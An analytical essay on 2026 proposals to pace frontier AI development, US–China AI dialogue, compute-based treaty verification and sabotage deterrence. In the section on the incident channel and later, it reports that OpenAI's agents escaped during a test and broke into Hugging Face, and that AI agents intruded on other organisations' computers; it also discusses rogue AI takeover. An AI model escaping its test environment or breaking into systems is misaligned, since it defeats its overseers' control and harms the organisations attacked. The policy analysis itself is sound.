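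Diario TI also notes that Altman and Brockman don't say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it. They rely on standards agreed between companies and give governments no particular role. This makes their proposal look easier to adopt than Amodei's, but antitrust law makes such agreements risky. Their proposal also suits an assurance game better than a prisoner's dilemma. OpenAI complains that it makes important safety decisions without knowing whether rivals follow similar standards, and published measurements would help with that. But measurements would not restrain a company that wanted to overtake rivals it knew were being careful. Amodei's law could, because it would impose the same limits on every American developer and punish those who ignored them.

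### A gift to China, or to Anthropic?

The most obvious objection to all these proposals is that they would benefit China. *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* (Leavy, 2026) sides with Trump. According to *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Amodei replies that the United States has other ways to restrain China and is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions. He asks Congress for three bills on chips: the two he supported in June and a Chip Security bill.

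This is a good reply to objections to a delay of two or three months, which fits inside the lead even if China keeps its pace, but it wouldn't justify a delay of a year. It also depends on Congress and the president tightening controls that Trump has been willing to loosen. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but thinks that Amodei and others assert the danger of a Chinese lead more than they demonstrate it. He doubts that a slightly better model would bring military domination by itself, and asks why anyone should assume that the United States would still control an AI powerful enough to do so.

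Other critics think a slowdown would mainly benefit Anthropic. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused the company in October 2025 of using fear to capture its regulators. The New Indian Express traces this kind of argument to the economist George Stigler, who held that industries usually acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit. A slowdown could help the leading companies, because rivals held to the same speed couldn't overtake them, and a rich company can afford expensive tests more easily than a new one.

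Some details of Amodei's proposal fit this theory badly. The waiting period applies to significantly more capable frontier models, so it would hold back the leaders most and give others time to catch up. He also opposes a federal law that would stop states from passing stricter ones. In his reply to the September essay, Sacks asked whether product liability could make new rules unnecessary. Mowshowitz quotes Amodei as answering that companies need both. Amodei wants them to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness even if they have complied with every safety law. An industry seeking protection would normally ask for the opposite on both points. This doesn't prove that his motives are pure, and Congress could still turn his outline into a law that protects incumbents. Rules that a company wants for selfish reasons may still be good, so the best way to check for capture is to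 read the final bill.

Political scientist Dave Karpf argues in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that Amodei is the wrong person to set the pace, whatever his motives. Karpf praises Amodei for admitting that commercial competition can make AI's dangers worse, but thinks Amodei's moral concerns and self-interest cannot be aligned. He notes that Amodei was not worried enough to delay the sale of Anthropic's shares. Karpf also rejects the comparison between METR's evaluators and bank supervisors, because banks listen to their supervisors only when the government can impose serious penalties, and METR can't impose any.

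Amodei largely concedes the last point in his November proposal, which would make evaluators compulsory and let the government block a model. He still thinks a company can improve the others by example. He asks candidates who choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice to tell the company they turned down, and he says that company then becomes much more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz likes this but suspects that some candidates name the practice to fit in at Anthropic. Even if the method works, it may do little to get rivals to adopt the costly measures they have so far declined to copy.

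### Is pacing enough?

Other critics think Amodei proposes far too little. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports that Congressman Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI too powerful for humans to control. Amodei answers that a pause is neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states must not build AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes companies can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

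The last reason matters most. If companies can make the risk "very small" by being careful, as Amodei thinks, they may need only a few extra months. Mowshowitz replies that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it. Good management solves most problems with today's systems, but Mowshowitz doubts that it will be enough for superintelligence. Outsiders also learn little from Anthropic's willingness to stop unless they know what evidence would change its mind. The pledge that it dropped in February had at least specified the capabilities that would trigger a pause.

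Lifland agrees with Amodei about evaluators, testing and the waiting period. But he thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead. He would therefore pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that the United States was serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If that failed because the Chinese Communist Party was determined to race, he would have American companies resume as slowly as they could without losing to China, while trying to slow China down.

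Lifland's fallback is close to what Amodei wants now. Amodei would first use part of the lead and pursue an agreement with China at the same time, while Lifland would risk more of the lead at the start to find out whether an agreement is possible. If China refused, the United States would have lost some months of its lead under Lifland's plan. If China were willing to agree, Amodei's more cautious approach could miss the chance, because a country that slows down only as far as its lead allows hasn't yet given up anything its rival would notice.

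## The US–China talks of 2026 and whether restraint can be checked

Lifland would risk some months of the American lead to find out whether China is willing to slow down. Whether that risk is worth taking depends on what China wants from AI and on whether each country could tell if the other was cheating.

### Is China racing to AGI?

China's official plans are mostly about using AI widely. In 2017 its cabinet, the State Council, set the goal of making China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. The targets in the council's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 include an adoption rate above 90 per cent for AI agents and AI-equipped devices by 2030. China could meet both goals without building anything smarter than a person. The Communist Party's Politburo did tell officials in April 2023 to attach importance to *tongyong rengong zhineng*, but this phrase can mean either AGI or general-purpose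 AI, and in the same sentence the Politburo told them to guard against the risks.

Some Chinese companies are more ambitious. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, has said his aim is AGI, and in February 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, called it his company's main goal. Alibaba promised that month to spend at least 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) on AI and cloud computing over three years. Microsoft expected to spend about $80 billion on AI data centres in its 2025 financial year alone. Export controls explain part of the difference, because they stop Alibaba from buying as many advanced chips as it would like.

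US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent says in TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that few orders have come in for Nvidia's H200, the best American chip that Chinese companies can buy under licence. A government that expected AGI within two years and thought the winner would dominate the world would probably buy every H200 it could get.

But China also has other sources of computing power. The Institute for Progress forecasts that by the end of 2027, nearly a third of China's advanced computing power will come from rented data centres abroad and another 7 per cent from smuggled chips, according to The Straits Times' *China's Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga*. So the missing orders are weaker evidence than they first appear.

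Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI policy at the University of Cambridge, argued in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025) that there is little evidence of a Chinese national effort to reach AGI or superintelligence first. He thinks Americans who talk as if there were such an effort may help create one. In 2018, he and the philosopher Stephen Cave warned that talk of a race can do harm even if nobody is racing, because it discourages careful discussion and encourages people to cut corners on safety.

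This answers the claim that Beijing has already decided to race, but it is less useful for predicting what Beijing will do next year. If American companies automate AI research, Chinese leaders might no longer be content to follow. They could also start a secret project, though a large one would need a lot of chips.

Beijing's response to Amodei's September essay left its view of a slowdown unclear. A foreign ministry spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, condemned "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" and called for cooperation, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Beijing hits back at calls to curb China's AI development* (2026). The state-run Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook". It objected to Amodei's measures to contain China, such as the chip controls, which is not the same as refusing a joint slowdown. China Daily's editorial *中美在人工智能领域的对话与合作有利于管控风险* (2026) likewise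 accused the United States of promoting cooperation on AI while restricting exports.

The head of China's Ministry of State Security has called for a system to prevent and manage AI security risks, the Los Angeles Times reports. But Chinese uses the same word for safety and security, and Chinese officials also apply it to threats to the party's rule, so his statement doesn't show that he is worried about losing control of AI.

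### The precedent of the atomic bomb

The United States has raced before against a rival that was not close to finishing. Physicists urged Franklin Roosevelt's government to study the atomic bomb because they feared that Germany would build one first. In 1942, the German army concluded that a bomb would take too long to affect the war, and Germany continued with only modest research. American investigators learned how little Germany had achieved in November 1944, when they captured a leading German physicist's papers in Strasbourg. The American project continued anyway. Its scientists tested a bomb in July 1945, ten weeks after Germany surrendered, and the United States dropped two on Japan in August.

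Joseph Rotblat, a Polish-born physicist, left the Manhattan Project at the end of 1944 because he had joined it out of fear that Germany would build a bomb, and it had become clear that Germany wasn't building one. Almost all of his colleagues stayed. Rotblat later wrote that their most common reason was scientific curiosity, since they wanted to know whether the bomb would work before they debated its use. By then the government also had other uses for it, such as ending the war with Japan and gaining an advantage over the Soviet Union. Evidence that China isn't racing might similarly fail to slow American AI, because companies would still want profits and generals would still want weapons.

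In 1942 the physicists couldn't know what Germany would do, and a German bomb would have been terrible, so the precedent doesn't show that they were wrong to start. A supporter of Amodei could make the same argument about China today. But the US government had about eight months between the discovery in Strasbourg and the first test, and it never seriously reconsidered the project. A government that hurries because of China could decide beforehand what evidence would lead it to slow down and who would look for it.

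America's success in building the atomic bomb also started a new race. The Soviet Union, which had run a small atomic project since 1943, made it a top priority after Hiroshima and tested its own bomb in 1949.

### What the two governments agreed in 2026

Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May to restart talks on AI safety, according to Chow's *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (2026). Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that in September, as part of their regular trade talks, the two sides held what China's Commerce Ministry called their first AI dialogue, although American and Chinese officials had already met once to discuss AI, in Geneva in 2024. Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng, who both work mainly on economic policy, led the September round. They can offer each other concessions on other subjects, but a dispute over chips or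 minerals could also stop the AI talks.

After Xi's visit to Washington on 24 September, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits, and a channel for reporting AI incidents. Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) points out that the announcement left unclear what would count as an incident and what each side would tell the other. Michael Kratsios, the White House's director of science and technology policy, soon wrote that the dialogue could not "drift toward global governance", according to Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026).

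Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi said the two countries should communicate more, prevent AI security risks and make sure AI always remains under human control, according to the state news agency's report, *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (杨 and 王, 2026). Trump told NBC that both men thought at least minimal limits would be good. Asked what "minimal" meant, he said they had not discussed definitions (張, *APEC｜特朗普：有與習主席討論AI 雙方一致認為設部份限制是好事*, 2026).

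Bessent said afterwards that the presidents had also agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included this. Such an agreement would go further than Xi's 2024 understanding with Joe Biden, which covered only the use of nuclear weapons. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* raises the question of whether a commander could approve a whole operation or would have to approve each strike. Neither government has explained how anyone would check compliance.

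The two governments have not agreed to limit AI development. Neither the September announcement nor the accounts of the Shenzhen meeting mention a cap on the size of training runs, a delay to any model or inspections. In Shenzhen, Trump said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence, so he would probably reject a treaty with international inspections.

The incident channel probably does not work yet. In mid-November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that public statements did not explain who would staff it or what would follow an alert. The two sides planned the next round of the dialogue for 27 November, according to udn's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, but it is unclear whether they met.

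The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Bessent expected that round to cover methods for testing advanced models before release. In Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), Gilad Abiri proposes the more ambitious topic of what developers must do before they may release a system. Agreement on that would constrain the release of AI but not its development.

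A working channel could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. In July, OpenAI's agents escaped during a test and broke into Hugging Face. If an American company's agents broke into a Chinese power company in the same way, Beijing might think the US government had attacked China, and a prompt warning might stop it from retaliating. But China doesn't always answer. In February 2023, its defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon.

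The channel would do less to slow the race, because each side would learn about the other's accidents but not how fast the other was advancing. The dialogue might help a little more. Former American officials told Chow that Washington could use it to learn how far China had advanced and where it was vulnerable. The United States therefore has a good reason to take part, but China has just as much reason to say little.

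Relations in other areas are mixed. In November the United States restricted Chinese companies' use of computing power abroad, and on 1 December China's Commerce Ministry said the restrictions were meant to suppress Chinese AI, according to 蕭's *商務部：美「商業風險提示」顛倒黑白 對中國法規污蔑抹黑*. Yet China had just extended its pause on export curbs for some critical minerals. The two armed forces held talks on crisis communications in early November, though progress on a memorandum about preventing accidents has been slow.

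The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) reports that Elbridge Colby, a senior Pentagon official, denied in early December that the United States wanted to strangle China or change its regime. Chinese leaders who have read Amodei on weakening autocracies from the inside may want more assurance than Colby's denial. Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December.

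### What inspectors could count

If the two countries agreed on a limit, they would need something to measure, and chips are the best candidate. A handful of companies make nearly all the advanced ones, each costs tens of thousands of dollars, and developers use tens of thousands of them or more to train a leading model. Data centres that hold that many chips need large buildings, cooling equipment and power lines that satellites can see.

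Inside the data centre, inspectors would have to tell whether the chips were training a new model or running an old one for customers. Yonadav Shavit proposed a method in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). The chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the model, and the developer would keep a record of each training run. Inspectors could then repeat small parts of the run to check that the snapshots matched the record.

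Inspectors could examine a random sample of the chips at a site instead of every one. If a forbidden training run used 1 per cent of the chips, a sample of 300 would have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of them (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). But this works only for chips that inspectors know about.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit that expects superintelligence built with current methods to cause human extinction, published a draft treaty in November 2025. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Aaron Scher and colleagues propose a coalition led by the United States and China. The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require monitoring of those above 10²². The limit for further training of an existing model would be 10²³. Anyone whose chips have more combined computing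 power than 16 Nvidia H100s would have to keep them at a registered site.

Llama 3.1 405B, Meta's largest model of 2024, took 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations to train, 38 times the treaty's ceiling. The treaty would let people keep using existing AI, but developers could not train another model of that size.

The table shows what a country could do with hidden chips, assuming that an H100 can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, that training runs at 40 per cent of that speed, and that each chip uses 1.4 kilowatts including cooling. The last column is based on a training run of 10²⁶ operations, the size above which California's 2025 frontier AI law applies.

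| Hidden H100 chips | Electricity | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations | Time to reach 10²⁶ operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| **16** | 22 kilowatts | 5 years | 495 years |
| **1,000** | 1.4 megawatts | 29 days | 8 years |
| **10,000** | 14 megawatts | 3 days | 9.5 months |
| **100,000** | 140 megawatts | 7 hours | 29 days |

A thousand chips use about as much electricity as a thousand American homes, so a government could easily hide them in a factory. Those chips could break the treaty's limit within a month but would need eight years to complete the larger run. An agreement could therefore still work despite several small hidden sites, at least if its aim was to prevent much larger training runs. A hidden site with 100,000 chips would defeat the agreement, but it would be much easier to find.

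Undeclared chips are a serious problem from the start. If China had the equivalent of a million H100s and had smuggled in 7 per cent of them, 70,000 would be missing from official records, enough to perform 10²⁶ operations in about six weeks. Inspectors could look for them by comparing each country's declared chips with the manufacturers' sales.

The chips that China rents abroad are easier to check than the chips it makes itself, because their owners could report how customers use them. The new American restrictions could make verification harder if they lead China to rely more on its own chips, because American companies don't know how many of those there are. Inspectors would then need access to Chinese chip factories.

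### How much cheating could an agreement bear?

Even a complete count of chips would leave two large gaps. One is further training of existing models, which has produced much of the progress in AI since late 2024. A thousand hidden chips could reach the treaty's limit of 10²³ operations in three days, and a violator could start from one of the many capable models that anyone can download.

The other gap comes from better algorithms. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing power needed to train a language model to a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, hidden chips could do the work of 64 times as many after four years. MIRI would therefore also ban research towards superintelligence, including work on more efficient training. Inspectors can't count ideas as they count chips, so they would have to rely on interviews, informers and spies.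 Scher and colleagues think their treaty would be sufficient if governments adopted it now, but concede that technical advances could weaken it and that the political will does not yet exist.

If algorithms keep improving at this rate, one of Tegmark's critics could be right that people will be able to build AGI on personal computers in about ten years. Suppose training AGI today would take 10²⁷ operations. A good home graphics card can perform about 3 × 10²¹ in a year, roughly 300,000 times too few. To close the gap, the number of operations needed would have to halve about 18 times, which would take about 12 years. But researchers discover better algorithms partly by testing them on large numbers of chips, so a treaty that took the chips away would probably slow them down and give governments more than 12 years.

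In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe think that traditional arms control suits AI badly. Inspectors can recognise a nuclear facility, but civilian and military AI are often identical and appear throughout the economy. Telling them apart would require access to a country's military and commercial secrets. Vaynman and Volpe call this a "dead zone" for arms control.

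They propose instead that leading states and companies form an "AI cartel" to make military AI recognisable, for example by using distinctive hardware or watermarks. Companies would have a reason to join because governments would pay more for approved systems and could shut others out of the market. The cartel could help enforce the understanding reached in Shenzhen about military decisions, but it would do little about loss of control, which could begin with a civilian model. MIRI's treaty partly avoids the dead zone because it caps every large training run, whatever the model is for, although inspectors would still need to enter secret sites.

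Arms control treaties have a mixed record. The Biological Weapons Convention took effect in 1975 without any inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly employed tens of thousands of people to break it. Under a 1987 treaty, inspectors from the United States and the Soviet Union each watched the other country destroy its missiles, almost 2,700 in total. Large data centres, like missiles, are relatively hard to hide, but research on algorithms could be concealed more easily, as the Soviet biological weapons programme was.

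If the race is an assurance game, inspections don't have to be perfect. Suppose the United States is at first 50 per cent sure that China will comply, and that inspectors would detect cheating 80 per cent of the time. If they find nothing, the United States can be 83 per cent sure that China is complying. That would justify restraint in the two LessWrong examples where a country had to be 44 or 62 per cent sure, but not in the one where it had to be 90 per cent sure. To reach 90 per cent, inspectors would need to detect cheating about 89 per cent of the time.

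If the race is a prisoner's dilemma, countries that cheat would also have to face a penalty. Under MIRI's plan, members could act against a country that tried to build superintelligence, using force as a last resort. It is hard to see who could do this to the United States or China without risking nuclear war.

### Deterrence by sabotage

Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, thinks that threats can restrain the great powers without a treaty. He wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. They describe a form of deterrence called mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, in which rivals would sabotage any state's attempt to gain dominance through AI. The rivals might begin by secretly interfering with training, then launch open cyberattacks, and finally bomb the data centres.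 Since every great power can do this to the others, none can expect its own bid to succeed.

Hendrycks and his co-authors think something like this situation already exists, and want governments to make it more stable. They say states should make clear in advance how they would respond to a bid for dominance, and build data centres far from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people. Their strategy also includes keeping AI out of terrorists' hands and building up domestic chip production.

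If they are right, Amodei's plan for democracies to hold a comfortable lead would probably provoke sabotage, as Katzke and Futerman also feared. Deterrence would prevent either the United States or China from getting far enough ahead to dominate the other.

The main objection is that nobody can tell when to attack, because a breakthrough inside a data centre, unlike a missile launch, can't be seen from outside. A rival might attack too late, after someone had copied the model elsewhere, or respond to a false alarm and start a war. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the RAND collection, points out that leaders act on what they believe about AGI, whether or not they are right. Fear that a rival was about to gain a decisive advantage could be enough to provoke an attack.

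A defender can answer that nuclear deterrence has also worked without perfect information. Governments would learn a lot by spying, and a state considering a bid for dominance would be deterred if it thought sabotage was likely enough to make the attempt a waste of money. This is a reasonable reply for a project that takes years and fills enormous data centres. It is less convincing if AI suddenly starts to improve itself much faster, because rivals might have only weeks to notice and agree on a response.

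In 2026, AI agents broke into other organisations' computers without orders from any government. This adds another difficulty, because a state could mistake such an accident for sabotage, or claim that its own sabotage was an accident. The new incident channel would help if each side trusted what the other said through it.

Sabotage also offers little protection if all the great powers approach superintelligence together. Each might tolerate the others' progress as long as none pulled ahead, until one of them built something it could not control. Wang now seems worried about this. According to VOA, he wrote in November 2026, as Meta's chief AI officer, that it was hard to imagine people keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times smarter than them.

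### Riding out the transition

Mueller treats attacks on AGI projects as a danger and describes three ways to avert them. A state can harden or hide its facilities so that an attack would probably fail, threaten to retaliate, or reassure its rival, for example by sharing technology. Threats of retaliation are hard to make credible if the attacker uses secret methods, because the victim may not know whom to punish.

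The "AGI Rideout" strategy that Mueller and David Frelinger published at RAND in 2026 relies mainly on resilience. It draws on the developments that made the Cold War nuclear rivalry more stable, of which missile submarines are the best known. Submarines could survive a surprise attack and strike back, so neither side had to fire first for fear of losing its weapons. Similarly, the United States would have less to fear from coming second if its power grid, networks and AI companies could withstand attack and its forces could counter new AI-enabled weapons.

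In the earlier worked example, the less the United States feared a Chinese victory, the more reason it had to stay out of a race that would make AGI harder to control. Better defences could therefore make restraint more attractive even without an agreement, although Frelinger and Mueller do not propose slowing AI down.

People who expect AGI to escape control raise the strongest objection, which is that a country could survive a Chinese cyberattack and still lose everything to an AI that nobody controlled, perhaps one of its own. Amodei would add that a country can't defend itself unless its AI is about as good as the attacker's.

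A supporter can reply that secure networks, protected power supplies and better defences against new diseases would also make it harder for a rogue AI to take over, at least if it was not vastly superior to its opponents. The United States could start building these defences without China's consent, and would still need many of them if it later joined a treaty or decided to race. How much they would help depends on how capable the first uncontrolled AI was and how many years the country had to prepare.
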